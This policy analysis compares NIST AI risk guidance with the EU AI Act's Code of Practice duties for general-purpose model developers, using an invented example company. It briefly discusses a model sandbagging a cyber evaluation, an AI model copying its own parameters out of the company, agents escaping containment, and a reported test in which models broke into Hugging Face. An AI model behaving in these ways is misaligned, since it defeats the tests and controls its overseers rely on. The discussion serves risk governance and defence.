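The AI RMF does not prescribe a form for these records, name a recipient outside the company or set a deadline. GOVERN 4.2 comes closest to naming an audience because it says teams also communicate about impacts "more broadly", but a talk to customers would satisfy it.

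Suppose the example developer releases the same model as the signatory on 2 March 2027. The model's cyber score is in an engineering database, the developer's risk tolerance is in a policy from the year before, and the head of product has signed the release decision. The developer has also demonstrated, under MEASURE 2.6, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. If the AI Office asked for an explanation, the developer's staff would need to gather these records and write the argument that connects them. They would probably find no record of what would make the argument fail, because no subcategory requires one.

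### Technical documentation under the Act

The example developer does not have to write a Model Report, but Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. This duty is separate from Article 55 and applies whether or not the provider signs the Code of Practice. Providers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

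Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Section 1 applies to all providers and covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also covers how the provider trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power, time and energy the training took. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. It adds a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, of adversarial testing, fine-tuning and how the software components fit together.

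Signatories split this documentation between two chapters of the Code. In the Transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) assigned Section 2 of the annex to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter. Under that Measure, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, which the AI Office can request. Most of Section 1 goes into the Transparency chapter's Model Documentation Form, a Commission template that non-signatories can also use.

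NIST's guidance gives the example developer a good start. Under MEASURE 2.9, the Generative AI Profile suggests documenting a model's proposed use, data sources, architecture, training methods and evaluation data. Other actions cover acceptable use policies and estimates of energy use. The developer would mainly have to add facts it already knows, such as the number of parameters and the 3×10^25 operations it used in training. This is probably where NIST's guidance matches the EU rules most closely, and a small team could fill the remaining gaps in a few weeks.

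The developer also needs a representative in the EU because it is an American company. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the documentation exists and keeps a copy for 10 years after the model's release, so the Code's retention period makes little practical difference.

Annex XI requires much less information than a Model Report contains, however. It requires test results but not the reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, random samples, outsiders' reports or plans for the next six months. The developer can also wait for a request before it sends anything. The AI Office can use its general powers to ask a non-signatory for the missing explanations, but it has to know what to ask for, and by then the model may have been on the market for months.

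### Cost and secrecy

Companies can reasonably object that Model Reports take time to prepare and expose secrets. In each report, a company describes how it trained its model, where its safeguards are weak and what it will build next, all of which would be useful to a competitor.

The Code protects providers' confidential information from competitors fairly well. The AI Office handles the reports under Article 78 of the Act, which obliges officials to protect trade secrets and have adequate cybersecurity. The Model Report describes the architecture and future plans only at a high level. The AI Office can request the detailed description of the architecture that signatories keep under Measure 10.1, but no Measure requires signatories to hand over the model's parameters. Providers that refuse to sign must still disclose their architecture and training methods on request under Annex XI.

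Espionage is a bigger worry, because unredacted reports from most of the leading Western developers would make the AI Office an attractive target, and a legal duty of confidentiality would not prevent theft. The Code lets the Office specify a "sufficiently secure channel" for access. Letting officials read the most sensitive passages on the company's own systems would be safer than collecting copies in Brussels.

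The effort of reporting is easier to defend. A developer that already publishes 200 pages on each model has done much of the writing, and it can reuse earlier work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the card for Fable 5.1, referred readers to the August risk report for the full case on misalignment. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750, can reduce the level of detail to fit their size and capacity. The example developer has 2,000 employees, so it would have to write the full version if it signed.

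The reports may be harder to read than to write. Prović put the number of models above the computing threshold at about 33 in July 2025. If each had a report as long as Anthropic's card, the AI Office would have more than 6,600 pages to read before the first update arrived. Prović also hoped the reports would create a record of which risk assessments turn out to be right, which no regulator currently has. Such a record would justify a lot of paperwork, but only if someone at the Office checks the old reports against what later happened.

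## Whether NIST's more specialised guidance closes the gap

So far the example developer has followed only the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote for a very wide range of organisations. Narrower guidance exists for companies like this one. NIST has drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful models and on the security of AI systems, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have adapted the AI RMF for general-purpose models. If the developer applied all of this as thoroughly as it applied the base guidance, it would come much closer to meeting the Code on testing and security, but it would gain much less on who is responsible for risk inside the company or when the AI Office is told about a problem.

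### NIST AI 800-1 on deliberate misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, is probably the closest thing NIST has to the Code. It is voluntary and still a draft. NIST released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it that same month, the institute became CAISI in June, and no final version seems to have followed. A company can still use the draft, but it is slightly awkward to cite to a regulator because NIST has left it unfinished for almost two years.

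The guidelines are for developers of large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to public safety. They have seven objectives:

1. identify how people might misuse the model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. mitigate it before deployment;
6. monitor the model for misuse and respond;
7. disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

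Each objective comes with practices, recommendations and a list of documents that would show what the company did. A company can use a different practice and explain in writing why it works at least as well. The Code treats substitutes similarly.

Before training, the developer forecasts its model's capabilities from those of models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles" that set out who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to take and what harm would follow. These are much like the Code's risk scenarios. The developer also matches each dangerous capability to the safeguards required for it, as a signatory does for its tiers. But the draft does not require the developer to define measurable tiers, or to include one that its model has not yet reached.

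#### Thresholds before deployment

In the invented cyber test, the model scored 38% against a limit of 50%, and the base guidance allowed the developer to compare the two numbers and release the model. AI 800-1 makes that harder. It recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can out of the model, using better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for the difference when they interpret the score. A developer that ignored under-elicitation would no longer be following the guidance.

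The U.S. AI Safety Institute leaves the size of the allowance to developers. It recommends only that they "consider" a margin of safety, and a larger one where the risk is more severe or less certain. The example developer could consider 15 points and settle on 5. It could also still raise its limit to 60%, because the draft lets companies adjust their planned safeguards when their risk tolerance changes, for example because expected benefits have increased. If the developer can't manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to modify or delay the deployment, whereas a signatory has promised not to proceed.

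The draft also covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose a competitor's downloadable model solves 36% of the 200 tasks in the cyber test, and the developer's model solves four more. The developer could conclude that releasing its model adds very little danger. This kind of argument is the ordinary way to assess a risk under AI 800-1, but the AI Office has told signatories to rely on it rarely.

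#### Outside testing and disclosure

The recommendations on red teams are good. The developer should choose people who are likely to succeed, considering their expertise, their independence from the company and any conflicting incentives. It should tell them at least as much about the model as an attacker would know. If they have less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving them deeper access or an easier task. It should also consider waiving its terms of service for them.

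However, independence is only one of several factors in choosing a red team, so a strong internal team could still qualify. These recommendations are also about testing safeguards. For tests of the model's underlying capabilities, the developer consults experts on the design but does not need outsiders to run them.

AI 800-1 comes closer to the Code on research after a model's release. It recommends that developers publish a safe harbour policy, promising not to take legal action against outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. Measure 3.5 of the Code contains a similar promise. But the Code also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which AI 800-1 only asks developers to consider.

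The draft is more demanding than the Code about publication. Under the draft, the developer regularly publishes a transparency report, for instance with each major version of its model, covering its test methods and results, its safeguards and how it made its decisions. A signatory to the Code has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The developer also records why it judged the risk of misuse to be adequately managed. This is an improvement on the base guidance, under which no single document contained that argument.

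The AI Office could read the transparency report like anyone else, but it would not see details the developer had left out for safety reasons, such as those that would help people get around the safeguards. A Model Report contains those details, and the Office would need them to judge whether the safeguards work.

The draft closes less of the gap on incident reporting. It recommends that developers define which misuse events they will report, put them in a standard format and share them with third parties such as incident databases and other developers. It sets no deadline and does not mention the AI Office. It also recommends sharing verified reports, whereas a signatory to the Code can't wait for verification and could easily miss a five-day limit if it did.

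#### The risks it leaves out

AI 800-1 covers two of the Code's four compulsory risks well. Its examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and it has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Harmful manipulation is not among the examples, although a developer could write a threat profile for it.

The draft guidelines don't cover loss of control, because they are about people who deliberately misuse a model. This is a little odd, since they define dual-use models to include those that can evade human control through deception. The Generative AI Profile has the same gap, so a developer could follow both and still release a model without testing for loss of control.

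### Cybersecurity guidance and Commitment 6

Article 55(1)(d) requires cybersecurity protection, though this is not one of the five duties compared here, and NIST has published detailed guidance on cybersecurity for decades. The two most useful documents are the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a set of outcomes for managing cyber risk, and SP 800-53, a long catalogue of security controls. SP 800-53 is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies.

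NIST is now adapting both for AI. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first matters most for Commitment 6. The profile, NIST IR 8596, is only a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December that year. Megas and colleagues also mentioned a separate series, then in development, to help organisations identify the most important SP 800-53 controls for AI systems.

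#### How Commitment 6 works

A signatory first names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and the group of ten professional hackers described earlier, who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. In the Future of Life Institute edition, insiders can be disgruntled employees, industrial spies who got hired, or the AI model itself, if it tries to copy its parameters out of the company.

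The signatory then takes the precautions in Appendix 4, which cover general security, unreleased parameters, the software that can access them, insiders, and checks that the precautions work. The signatory may replace any precaution with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The obligation ends once the signatory publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

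SP 800-53 has a reasonable counterpart for many of these precautions:

| Precaution in the Code | Closest control in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Register of every device that stores parameters | CM-8, system component inventory |
| Encryption of stored parameters | SC-28, protection of information at rest |
| Access only for people and software that need it | AC-6, least privilege |
| Rules on removable media | MP-7, media use |
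| Background checks | PS-3, personnel screening |
| Training on insider threats | AT-2(2), insider threat training |
| Frequent red-teaming | CA-8(2), red team exercises |
| Sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself | SC-39, process isolation, though not designed with AI models in mind |

The controls are often less exact than the Code, because NIST leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. Under AC-2, for example, a company reviews its user accounts at whatever interval it chooses. Under the Code, signatories check who and what has access to unreleased parameters at least every six months. The example developer could fill in the AC-2 blank with "every six months" or "every two years".

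Under NIST's guidance, developers still have to choose which attacker to defend against. In November 2026, NIST released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, with comments open until 18 December. Developers can use its terms to describe an attacker, but they have to decide how strong that attacker is. Under AI 800-1, companies also consider who might want to steal a model and how sophisticated those people are. A company could copy the Code's description of the ten hackers in a few minutes, but showing that its defences would stop them might take months of testing.

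#### The model as an insider

Most security guidance assumes that the attacker is a person. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers attacks by AI agents. It contains ten voluntary practices and appeared in October, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It advises companies to limit what their AI agents can reach on a network, restrict any channel through which an agent could copy a model's parameters, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

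AI 800-1 omits loss of control, and these practices partly make up for that. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They also define near misses. The example developer would be better at containing a model and noticing when it escapes. It would still need tests to estimate how likely its model is to try to escape, and a limit on how much of that risk to accept.

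One of the ten practices is to notify government, which is more explicit than anything in the AI RMF. But the developer's duty to report to the AI Office would still come from Article 55.

#### Is this where NIST alignment helps most?

With NIST's cybersecurity publications added, security is probably the closest match with EU rules. With only the base guidance, the closest match was the technical documentation required under the Act. Security moves ahead because Commitment 6 sets objectives, and a company that has properly implemented SP 800-53 will have met many of them. Where its NIST controls differ from those in Appendix 4, a signatory could present them as substitutes. The example developer could make the same argument to show that its protection is "adequate" under the Act, provided it also specifies which attackers it is defending against and tests its defences against them.

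Good security does little to meet the five duties, though, because a company can protect a model's parameters perfectly and still sell access to a model that is too dangerous to release.

### The Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts the AI RMF for developers of the most advanced models. Most of the researchers who wrote it work at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It uses NIST's subcategories and the word "profile", but NIST did not write or issue it, so a company that follows it can't describe it to the AI Office as US government guidance. Version 1.1, from January 2025, includes actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

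Barrett and colleagues picked out nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

| Subcategory | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 1.1 | Reviews the other priority steps before each major go/no-go decision |
| GOVERN 2.1 | Takes responsibility for risks it is well placed to assess or manage, compared with others in the supply chain |
| MAP 1.5 | Sets risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
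| MAP 1.1 | Identifies foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts |
| MAP 5.1 | Identifies whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Uses red teams and adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities |
| MEASURE 1.1 and 3.2 | Tracks important risks even if it can't yet measure them |
| MANAGE 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Reduces risk with controls such as independent audits and staged release |
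| GOVERN 4.2 | Includes risk factors in its reports to regulators, users and others, as appropriate |

The step on MAP 1.5 helps the example developer most, because any written tolerance satisfies NIST's own version. Barrett and colleagues quote the AI RMF's introductory passage on stopping development when catastrophic risks are present as an example of a threshold, which makes that passage part of the minimum under their profile. They don't attach a number to it, and the developer still decides when a risk is catastrophic.

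The profile also covers a wider range of risks than AI 800-1. Its list of factors that could lead to severe harm includes weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks. Version 1.1 also has more on sandbagging, which matters for the cyber test because a score of 38% would be meaningless if the model had deliberately underperformed.

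The specialised guidance helps less with responsibility inside the company. The priority step on GOVERN 2.1 mainly covers how to divide work between a developer and the companies that build on its model. The head of AI risk could still report to the head of product. The guidance lists independent auditing as one of several possible controls to use "as appropriate", so the developer could choose staged release instead.

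Barrett and colleagues tested their guidance retrospectively on foundation models. This kind of test can show whether the guidance is practical and where developers' records are thin, but not that the guidance would have changed a decision to release a model, because the developers had already made those decisions without it.

The researchers also published a mapping of the profile to standards and regulations, including the finalised AI Act. The developer could use it as a first draft of its case on Article 55. But the mapping dates from January 2025, six months before the final Code, so it can't replace a gap analysis against the Code's Measures. It is also only the researchers' opinion of how their guidance relates to the law, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree with it.

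### What other developers already do

The developer might learn more from its competitors than from any profile. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for existing examples of what the Code's drafters were proposing. For each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft, they collected passages that seemed relevant from public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, published by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

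For most of the measures, at least five companies had published relevant passages. This helps answer the complaint that the Code's drafters invented burdens no company had ever accepted. It also suggests that a developer could make good progress on the measures by copying the better safety frameworks in its industry. For the remaining measures, fewer than five companies had published anything relevant, so the developer would have fewer examples to copy.

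Stelling and colleagues said explicitly that they were not judging legal compliance. A relevant passage might describe only part of a measure, and it shows what a company published, not what its staff did. Five companies could each have a precedent for a different measure without any of them coming close to following all the measures. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, whereas the final chapter has ten, so a match with the draft may not carry over to the final text.

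These precedents could create difficulties for a non-signatory because the Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at the time. If five competitors already publish a practice that the example developer doesn't follow, the AI Office can reasonably ask why it can't do the same, and the lack of a NIST requirement would be a weak justification.

### The five duties with base and extended guidance

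The table measures the example developer against the Code, which is more demanding than Article 55. "Base guidance" is the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile. "Extended guidance" adds AI 800-1, NIST's cybersecurity publications and the Berkeley profile. A duty is "met" only if every company that fully followed the guidance would do what the Code requires. It is "not met" if a company could follow all the guidance and do none of what the Code requires.

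Only the mark for independent evaluation changes, because of the safe harbour for outside researchers. The developer makes real progress on risk acceptance and model reports, but not enough to fully meet either duty.

| Duty | Base guidance | Extended guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether risk is acceptable | **Partly met:** written tolerance, but no compulsory tiers or margin | **Partly met:** thresholds and all four risks, but the margin is optional |
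| Allocating responsibility | **Partly met:** clear roles, but no separation | **Partly met:** clearer incident roles, but still no separation |
| Independent evaluation | **Not met:** internal testers are enough | **Partly met:** safe harbour for researchers, but no compulsory outside tests |
| Incident reporting | **Partly met:** good records, but no deadline | **Partly met:** better detection, but no EU deadline |
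| Model reports | **Partly met:** scattered records and no single argument | **Partly met:** written argument and public report, but no full report to the AI Office |
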